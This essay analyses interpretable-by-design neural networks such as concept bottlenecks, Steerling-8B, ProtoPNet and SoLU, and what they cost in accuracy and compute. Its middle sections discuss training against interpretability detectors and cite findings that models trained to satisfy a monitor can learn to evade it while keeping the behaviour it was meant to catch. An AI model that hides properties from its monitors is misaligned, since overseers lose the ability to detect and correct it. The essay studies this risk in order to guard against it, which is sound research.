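A structural constraint fixes how the network computes its output. In a concept bottleneck, for example, the label predictor receives only the concept scores. This holds for every input, and training can't weaken it. The scores are certain to have a causal role, but they may not represent the concepts they are named after.

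A label loss compares a variable with labels that people or an annotating model assigned beforehand. The network can't change the labels, so it can lower this loss on new inputs only by predicting the labels better. A low loss on new inputs shows that the variable matches its label on similar data. The variable may still carry extra information, as it did in the leakage experiments, or rely on the wrong cue.

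A detector penalty trains a network to lower the reading of a tool that looks for a property in the network's activations. Nobody supplies a correct answer for each input. The reading falls if the network loses the property, but also if the network represents it in a form the tool misses.

Mowshowitz's rule best fits training that penalises a network when a detector finds misbehaviour. None of the main designs does this, but some penalise a statistic of the activations, which has a similar weakness.

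| Design | Fixed by structure | Fitted to labels | Penalised measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept whitening | Axes uncorrelated and at right angles | Rotation towards concept examples | None |
| β-VAE | Nothing that selects the axes | Nothing | Departure from independent normal variables |
| ProtoPNet | Class scores computed from similarities to stored patches | Distances to prototypes of each class | None |
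| Concept bottleneck | Answer computed from concept scores alone | Concept scores | Surplus information, in one variant |
| SoLU | Neurons compete within a layer | Nothing | None |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Most weights exactly zero | Nothing | None |
| Steerling-8B | Each logit splits into concept terms and a residual | Concept activations | Overlap between named and unnamed concepts |

The β-VAE and its relatives are the clearest case of a measure improving without the property it is meant to track. Locatello and colleagues found that stronger penalties usually decorrelated the encoder's noisy samples but not its means, which researchers use as the representation.

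A network that uses SoLU can look more interpretable than it is, even without a loss for interpretability, because people read its activations before the layer normalisation, which could restore hidden features.

ProtoPNet is trained on class labels, so its loss contains no information about which image patches look alike to a person. Researchers name the parts of a weight-sparse transformer only after training, so the names carry the usual risks of post-hoc interpretation.

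### Whether Steerling's concepts affect its output

Steerling-8B has a weaker structural constraint than a concept bottleneck. As in PRISM, the residual contains whatever part of the hidden state h the concepts leave out, so in ordinary use the output matrix receives the same vector it would if the module were removed and nothing else changed.

Whether a concept has a causal effect on the output can depend on whether the intervention holds the residual fixed. In the earlier example, the known concepts contribute 2.1 to the logit of "surgery", the unknown concepts 0.9 and the residual −0.4, for a total of 2.6. If a medical concept supplies 1.2 of the 2.1, setting its activation to zero while holding the residual fixed lowers the logit to 1.4. But if the module recomputes the residual from the same h, the residual's contribution rises from −0.4 to 0.8 and the logit stays at 2.6.

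The LessWrong post has a point about the architecture, but it leaves out much of the training. Some training steps drop the residual or replace the named sum with one built from the true labels. In those steps the prediction depends on the concept embeddings, so they have to become useful. Guide Labs wrote that the losses "ensure" that the model routes signal through concepts, but "encourage" would be more accurate. In the paper, Madsen and colleagues warn that without such losses the residual could absorb most of the prediction and leave the split "algebraically exact but practically vacuous".

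The steering experiments are evidence against the post's strongest claim. Adding a concept's direction to the hidden states made the concept appear in the generated text, which a meaningless direction would not reliably do. However, the experiments do not test whether the model relied on that concept when making predictions without steering.

The incentive to hide something also differs from the case Mowshowitz had in mind. When misbehaviour earns a model more reward, training against a detector encourages misbehaviour that the detector misses. Hiding that a passage is about missing pets would not improve Steerling's performance in training, but storing extra clues about the next word in the activation of its missing-pets concept would. Leakage is therefore the more likely way for its concept readings to go wrong.

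### The dispute over using internals in training

Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, wants to use them to control what a model learns. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) gives the example of a text containing basic maths in the style of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at maths and also learns to talk like a pirate. To separate the two effects, Goodfire uses the features that a sparse autoencoder has found. For each feature, it takes the inner product of the training gradient and the feature's direction, weights it by the feature's activation and averages over the text. A person could then keep the changes related to maths and reject those related to pirates.

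According to Goodfire, simply deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails because fitting the data still requires pirate-speak, so the model learns another way to produce it. The company looks for methods that do not conflict with fitting the data.

Its best evidence concerns hallucinations, false statements that a language model presents as fact. Goodfire used a hallucination probe to reward a model during training, but ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model, so changes to the trained model's internal representations could not affect how the copy represented a given text. Goodfire reports that this worked well at reducing hallucinations and kept working over billions of tokens of training. The probe could also still detect hallucinations in the trained model. The result comes from the company and covers one behaviour. Hallucination may be a favourable case, since a model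 can avoid the penalty honestly by admitting that it doesn't know.

Experiments have found that models trained to satisfy a monitor can learn to evade it while keeping the behaviour it was meant to catch, and Goodfire accepts that naive training against a probe has this problem. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, a LessWrong post by Satya Benson raises the concern that optimisation pressure will also degrade the tools in Goodfire's approach. Splitting a gradient into labelled parts gives control only over the parts that the tool can identify. The model could still learn something unwanted from the rest of the gradient, much as information about a concept can remain in a residual channel.

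Some supporters of the approach share this concern. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) calls training on interpretability the most promising way to align these systems, because current methods work by defining what counts as a good output. But it warns that subtle mistakes could destroy people's ability to interpret a model and bring no lasting progress on alignment.

Byrnes defends a narrower exception, modelled on the human brain. People feel compassion when they believe that a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away, so some innate reward must respond to learned beliefs. In Byrnes's account, this reward changes what a person wants but does not directly reshape the beliefs that trigger it, because a separate process updates beliefs. Language models lack this separation, and Byrnes expects that even a system with it could fail in less direct ways.

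Limiting which weights an interpretability signal can change reduces the risk that a network learns to satisfy a measure without having the property. Concept whitening's examples adjust only the rotation, so they do not directly train the network to produce activations that suit the test. In Steerling, the independence loss updates only the small network that computes the unnamed activations, so it can't directly alter the named activations or the transformer layers. The concept loss does reach those layers, but it relies on outside labels, which also reduces the risk. Even when a signal is restricted to certain weights, the others can still adapt in later training steps.

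To address the loss of independent checks, Goodfire proposes training with one set of tools and testing with another. Training needs tools that take little compute, whereas a test before release can use slow and thorough ones. Suppose the 42 networks in the example took a second test with the same error rates as the first. If its errors were independent of the first test's, about 33 networks would pass, and 98 per cent of those would be good. If it made the same errors, all 42 would pass and the share would stay at 86 per cent. Goodfire recognises this limit, since many current tools rely on the same assumptions about how networks represent features. It describes its proposal as hypothetical and needing extensive testing before anyone uses it on a leading model.

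### Checks kept out of training

Madsen and colleagues compute Steerling's metrics on text kept out of training, which tests whether the results carry over to new passages but not whether they hold under a new measure. The concept and independence losses are themselves training losses, and the reconstruction loss directly affects concept contribution. Only known concept alignment had no corresponding loss during pretraining, and the steering phases of mid-training later brought it close to a training target too. Its score still shows no sign of inflation, since it fell short of both forecasts.

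Setting a Steerling concept to zero while holding the residual fixed produces the predicted change whatever the concept is called, so this intervention can't show whether the name is right. A better test is to edit the input. If someone changes "our dog is missing" to "our bicycle is missing", the activation of "missing pet" should fall, and predictions that depended on it should change. If the activation stays at 0.6, the name is wrong or incomplete.

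The validity condition in the formal definition of inherent interpretability requires training to have prepared the model for an intervention, since a model's response to an unfamiliar state may reflect only how it extrapolates. But a model that has practised an intervention may simply have learned to respond well to it. Researchers could address both concerns by injecting some concepts during training and testing the intervention on others.

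Researchers can test whether a concept is confined to its assigned unit by searching for it outside that unit. For Steerling, they could collect passages with and without missing pets, record the unknown sum and the residual for each, and train a new non-linear classifier on these recordings to tell the passages apart. The classifier should have some success, because passages about missing pets also tend to mention streets and phone numbers. The researchers would therefore compare it with a classifier that receives only the true labels of the other concepts. If the first classifier does better, deleting the information about missing pets from the unknown sum and the residual would show whether the model uses it.

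Madsen and colleagues defend their linear measure of independence by arguing that the logits are linear in the concept terms, so linear independence keeps the contributions separate. It does, but it doesn't ensure that all the information about a concept stays in its named term. An unnamed copy of "missing pet" with no linear correlation to the original would not be penalized, and could still affect the output after someone suppressed the named concept.

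Readers who don't know the labels can test whether a name fits. Madsen and colleagues point out that a person may find a label reasonable without having arrived at it independently. Their study of the concept library accounted for this, but their alignment metric does not, because the judge sees the concept's name beside its tokens.

A blind test would show people only the tokens, or passages at several levels of activation, and ask them to pick the concept from five similar names. Random guesses would be right 20 per cent of the time. Including weak activations would guard against names that fit only the strongest activations.

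Developers can end up optimizing for any of these checks even if it is not part of a loss function. If they try several designs and release the one that does best on a blind test, they have selected for that test, as in the example of the 42 networks. To avoid this, they could have people who take no part in choosing the model run the final test, using concepts and passages the developers have not seen.

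## What interpretability by design costs in accuracy and compute

Making part of a network readable restricts how the network can do its task, and many people assume that this must make it less accurate. A short argument seems to prove them right. Let F be the set of all models that a researcher could train, and let G be the models in F that meet some standard of interpretability. Every model in G is also in F, so

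lowest training loss in G ≥ lowest training loss in F

The two sides are equal if one of the best models in F also belongs to G. Otherwise the standard has a price.

### What the argument leaves out

The inequality is true, but it concerns only the lowest training loss achievable in each set. People who use a model care about its errors on new data, and a model chosen from the larger set can make more of them.

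Suppose a researcher fits a linear regression to 100 measurements that contain random noise with a variance of 1. If a model with p coefficients can represent the true relationship, its expected squared error is 1 − p/100 on the training measurements and 1 + p/100 on new measurements at the same inputs. A model with 50 coefficients has expected errors of 0.50 and 1.50, and a model with 5 has expected errors of 0.95 and 1.05, so the smaller model does better on new data despite its higher training error. If 5 coefficients can't capture the whole relationship, the part they miss adds the same amount to both of the smaller model's errors. The smaller model still has a lower expected error on new data if that amount is below 0.45.

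Training also doesn't reliably find the best model in a set. Gradient descent ends at one of many possible combinations of weights, and a constraint may lead it to a better or a worse one.

Some designs don't restrict which functions a network can compute. Because of their residuals, Steerling-8B and PRISM can compute everything that the same networks could compute without concepts or prototypes. If they perform worse, the cause must be how they are trained or the capacity and computation that the added parts use.

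### Rudin's case against a general trade-off

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the "Occam dilemma". He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that such a trade-off is necessary.

Rudin's claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age and number of past arrests. On such data, she writes, a short list of rules or a logistic regression often does about as well as a deep network. Her best-known example is a list of rules that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from one Florida county, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a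 commercial tool that uses more than 130 factors.

COMPAS is a weak baseline because experts designed it without machine learning. Stronger evidence comes from the studies Rudin cites in which standard machine learning methods also did no better than interpretable ones at predicting recidivism. In a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed just as well, and *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) presents a single decision tree that matches the black boxes on FICO's data.

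Interpretability can also raise accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Readable results helped the team find errors in the data and reprocess it, which improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. The inequality doesn't account for this gain because it applies only to a fixed dataset.

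Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that Breiman mistook the limits of one algorithm for the limits of decision trees. His 1984 method, CART, grows and prunes a tree by rules of thumb and never optimises the tree as a whole. Newer algorithms look for the model that minimises

share of training examples misclassified + λ × size of the model

where size might be the number of rules. With λ = 0.01, the algorithm gives up one percentage point of training accuracy to remove a rule. So Rudin's own methods put a price on simplicity, and her claim is that accurate models often exist at a low price. She accepts that finding them takes more computation and more knowledge of the subject than training a black box.

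### Rashomon sets

Rudin's explanation for these results is that many different models fit the same data almost equally well, and some of them are likely to be interpretable. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as every model f in F for which

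training loss of f ≤ lowest training loss in F + θ

where θ is a tolerance that the researcher chooses. If the lowest training error is 20 per cent and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model with an error of up to 21 per cent. The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of F.

Suppose F contains 100,000 models, of which 1,000 are in the Rashomon set and 500 are simple. If the simple models were a random sample of F, the chance that the Rashomon set contained at least one of them would be about 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3 per cent. If the Rashomon set had only 10 members, that chance would be about 5 per cent.

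Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that simple models aren't a random sample. Their more realistic theorem assumes that every model in F has a simple model close to it, and that models close together have similar losses. Any Rashomon set wide enough to contain one of these neighbourhoods then contains a simple model. This is a strong assumption, because it means the best model also has a simple model close to it, so the trade-off is already small. The size of the Rashomon set determines how close that simple model has to be.

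Nobody can confirm directly that the true Rashomon set contains a simple model, because this depends on each model's loss over all possible data. Semenova and colleagues suggest that if several standard algorithms perform about equally well without overfitting, the Rashomon set is probably large and a search for an interpretable model is more likely to succeed. They also studied 52 public datasets with decision trees of increasing depth and polynomials of increasing degree. In every case, added complexity reduced the training error up to a point and then barely changed it.

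Even where a simple model exists, it may not be readable. The random-sample theorem calls one class of models "simpler" than another only because it contains fewer models, so a small set of opaque networks would qualify.

### Why images and text are harder cases

Rudin attributes large Rashomon sets to noise. When an outcome is partly random, such as whether someone will be arrested, very flexible models fit random patterns in the training data and do badly on new data. Researchers respond by choosing from a simpler class of models, a larger share of which are about equally good.

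Rudin counts vision and language among the non-noisy problems, where complex neural networks dominate. A picture of a chair, for example, always shows a chair. She concedes that the Rashomon effect may be weaker on such problems. The designs with built-in concepts, prototypes or sparse parts mostly work on images and text, so her strongest evidence comes from other kinds of problems.

Language modelling doesn't fit the non-noisy group well, since many different words can follow the same text. But noise isn't enough for the argument to work, because a short list of rules can't approximate a language model, however unpredictable the next word is.

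*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by Rudin and colleagues, argues that image classifiers have Rashomon sets too, because networks with prototypes or disentangled concepts were as accurate as unconstrained ones. Whether two networks count as equally accurate depends on the tolerance chosen. The largest loss for a ProtoPNet on birds was 3.5 percentage points, which is within a tolerance of four points but not one. These networks are also only partly interpretable, so their results support the claim that a network with a readable layer can have good accuracy, which is much weaker than the claim that a fully readable network can.

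Concept bottleneck models lost accuracy on bird classification, and weight-sparse transformers need far more compute than dense ones. These results don't rule out better interpretable models, just as CART's results didn't settle what decision trees can do.

### Accuracy, compute and labour

The simplest way to measure the drawback of interpretability by design is by the accuracy lost at equal model size. A one-point loss increases errors proportionally more when accuracy is high. A drop from 98 to 97 per cent increases errors by 50 per cent, while a drop from 55 to 54 per cent increases them by about 2 per cent.

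For language models, a more useful figure is the extra compute needed to reach the same loss. Converting one into the other requires a scaling curve, which relates loss to training compute. Take an invented curve for an ordinary model:

loss = 2 + C^(−0.1)

where C is the compute in units of 10¹⁸ operations. With 1,000 units, the ordinary model has a loss of 2.50. Suppose an interpretable model trained with the same 1,000 units has a loss of 2.55. The ordinary model would reach 2.55 with only 386 units, so the interpretable one needs about 2.6 times as much compute. A gap of 2 per cent in loss has become a gap of 160 per cent in compute.

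If both models get a million units of compute and the gap is still 0.05, the ordinary model has a loss of 2.25 and the interpretable model has a loss of 2.30. The ordinary model would have reached 2.30 with about 163,000 units, so the interpretable model now needs 6.1 times as much compute for the same loss. This multiple grows even when the gap in loss stays constant, because each further improvement takes more compute than the last.

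Madsen and colleagues say that interpretability adds "a small, fixed scaling offset rather than a growing penalty". If this means the loss is always 0.05 higher, the compute multiple grows with scale, as in the example. If it means the loss is always 2 per cent higher, the multiple is constant, provided both curves are pure power laws with the same exponent. But the curves that Madsen and colleagues fitted have different slopes, so the gap between them changes with scale.

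The concept module itself needs little computation in a large model. By their formula, it adds about 1.8 billion operations per token in Steerling-8B, less than 4 per cent of what the transformer layers use. This figure does not include any effect on the loss.

The third requirement is human labour to label the concepts. The knee X-ray dataset used for concept bottlenecks has 36,369 images and ten concepts, or 363,690 labels. If each label took a specialist five seconds, the whole dataset would take about 505 hours. Language models can do such work instead, which replaces human labour with compute. Madsen and colleagues labelled more than a trillion tokens this way, but their formula for training compute covers only the transformer and the concept module. The labelling takes additional compute, although later models could reuse the labels.

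### The measured costs side by side

The designs' costs come in different units, and so do the amounts of interpretability they buy. "Points" are percentage points of accuracy.

| Design | Baseline | Cost found | Measured by | What became readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept whitening, scenes | Same network before the change | 0.6 points lower to 0.2 higher | Chen and colleagues, its designers | Three axes in one layer |
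| Concept whitening, crystals | Same network with batch normalisation | 0.6 points lower | Other researchers | Three angles between atoms, in one layer |
| Flow with orthogonal directions | Flow without the penalty | 2.5 times as long per training step | Galperin and Köthe, its designers | 121 repeatable features, some of them nameable |
| ProtoPNet, birds | Same base network | 3.5 points lower to 2.9 higher | Chen, Li and colleagues, its designers | The final comparison with stored patches |
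| PRISM | Ordinary language model of equal size | About equal to 2.35 points lower with equal data | Ley and colleagues, its designers | The last step, apart from a residual |
| Concept bottleneck, birds | Ordinary network | 2.4 to 6.8 points lower, plus concept labels | Koh and colleagues, its designers | The inputs to the label predictor |
| Concept bottleneck, text | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | Within 0.6 points | Sun and colleagues, its designers | The inputs to the last layer |
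| SoLU | Ordinary transformers | Equal to a model 0.95 to 1.05 times its size | Elhage and colleagues, its designers | The strongest activations of about 60 per cent of neurons in models of up to 40 layers |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Dense models of similar ability | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, its designers | Circuits for simple coding tasks |
| Sparse Transformer | Dense model with equal loss | Eight times as many neurons per layer | Korznikov and colleagues, its designers | What activates many of the neurons |
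| Steerling-8B | Six open models trained with 2 to 16 times the compute | 6.2 points lower on average | Madsen and colleagues, its designers | The last step, apart from unnamed concepts and a residual |

Designers measured almost all of these differences in accuracy and compute themselves. They know best how to train their own models, but they also benefit from a favorable result and usually choose the baseline.

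Most of the designs that lose the least accuracy constrain one layer, and the design that needs the most compute constrains nearly every weight. SoLU is an exception because it changes every feed-forward block with almost no effect on accuracy or compute, though it may also hide some features.

### How a cost can look lower than it is

The choice of baseline can determine whether an interpretable model appears to lose accuracy. Steerling-8B compares well with LLaMA2 7B and poorly with OLMo 2 7B, but these models also differ from it in their training data, methods and compute. Such training choices can have large effects on scores. In a short trial by Madsen and colleagues, changing only how many tokens the model had to restore raised its MMLU score from 28.0 to 41.6 per cent, a gain of more than twice Steerling's average gap to the other six models.

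Comparing a deep network with a poor interpretable method makes the accuracy lost to interpretability look larger than it is. Rudin objects to comparing the 1984 version of CART with a modern deep network and attributing the whole difference to interpretability.

Starting from a trained network also makes it harder to see how interpretability affects accuracy and compute. Chen and colleagues added concept whitening to trained classifiers and continued training for one epoch. If the original training had lasted 90 epochs, the constraint would have applied for only one of 91 epochs, and the earlier layers had already learned useful features without it. The test measures how much accuracy a good network loses when it is modified, which is what matters to someone who already has one. It doesn't measure how well the network would have learned under the constraint from the beginning, and the total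 compute includes the original training. Concept bottlenecks that rely on CLIP similarly benefit from the training of an unconstrained model.

A design can also appear to lose little accuracy because only a small part of it is interpretable. Espinosa Zarlenga's bottleneck with few bird concepts became far more accurate with unnamed activations added. The higher accuracy alone would suggest that interpretability barely reduces accuracy, but the named concepts don't account for the gain. The accuracy of a design with such a residual channel is therefore hard to judge without also knowing its accuracy when the channel is removed.

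### Comparisons under matched conditions

A matched comparison gives both models the same data, compute and care in tuning. The 2026 scaling experiments by Madsen and colleagues come close, since the models with and without the concept module used the same data, optimiser, schedule and peak learning rate. But a learning rate that suits an ordinary model may be wrong for one with three extra losses, so the two may not have been equally well tuned.

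The two groups share two compute budgets, 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. These are the smallest budgets for the concept models, where the library has the largest effect, so a direct comparison there would probably overstate how much the module harms a large model. Fitted curves extend the comparison, but they are not good evidence that the module helps. For next-token models, the estimated loss with unlimited parameters and data is 1.86 without concepts (90 per cent interval 1.52 to 1.93) and 1.19 with them (0.49 to 1.59). These intervals overlap slightly, and the fixed size of the library probably distorts the curves.

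Comparisons of loss between papers are even less reliable for diffusion models, because losses are comparable only when they are estimated with the same method. Madsen and colleagues applied four estimation methods to the same diffusion models and got values that differed by up to 1, far more than interpretability could plausibly add to the loss.

PRISM, also from 2026, offers a cleaner test because Ley and colleagues trained ordinary models of the same size on the same text. On one body of text, PRISM needed five times as many tokens to match the ordinary model's benchmark average, which at equal size means roughly five times the training compute. On another, the largest PRISM matched the ordinary model's average without extra data, so the design doesn't always need five times the compute.

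For large image datasets, Chen and colleagues' results on Places365 are close to a matched comparison, but they lack a control for the extra epoch of training. A stricter test would be to train both versions from scratch and increase the number of named axes until accuracy fell.

Barbiero and colleagues deny that there is a trade-off, partly on theoretical grounds. They argue that a model can satisfy their conditions for interpretability without being limited in which functions it can represent. If so, G can do everything F can, and the opening inequality no longer implies a loss. But two models that can represent the same functions may need very different amounts of data and compute to learn them, so the claim also depends on experiments, such as their comparison of language models. Designers can build the conditions into the architecture or only encourage them through the training loss.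 Researchers comparing accuracy and compute should report which approach was used, since a model that only partly meets the conditions is less constrained.
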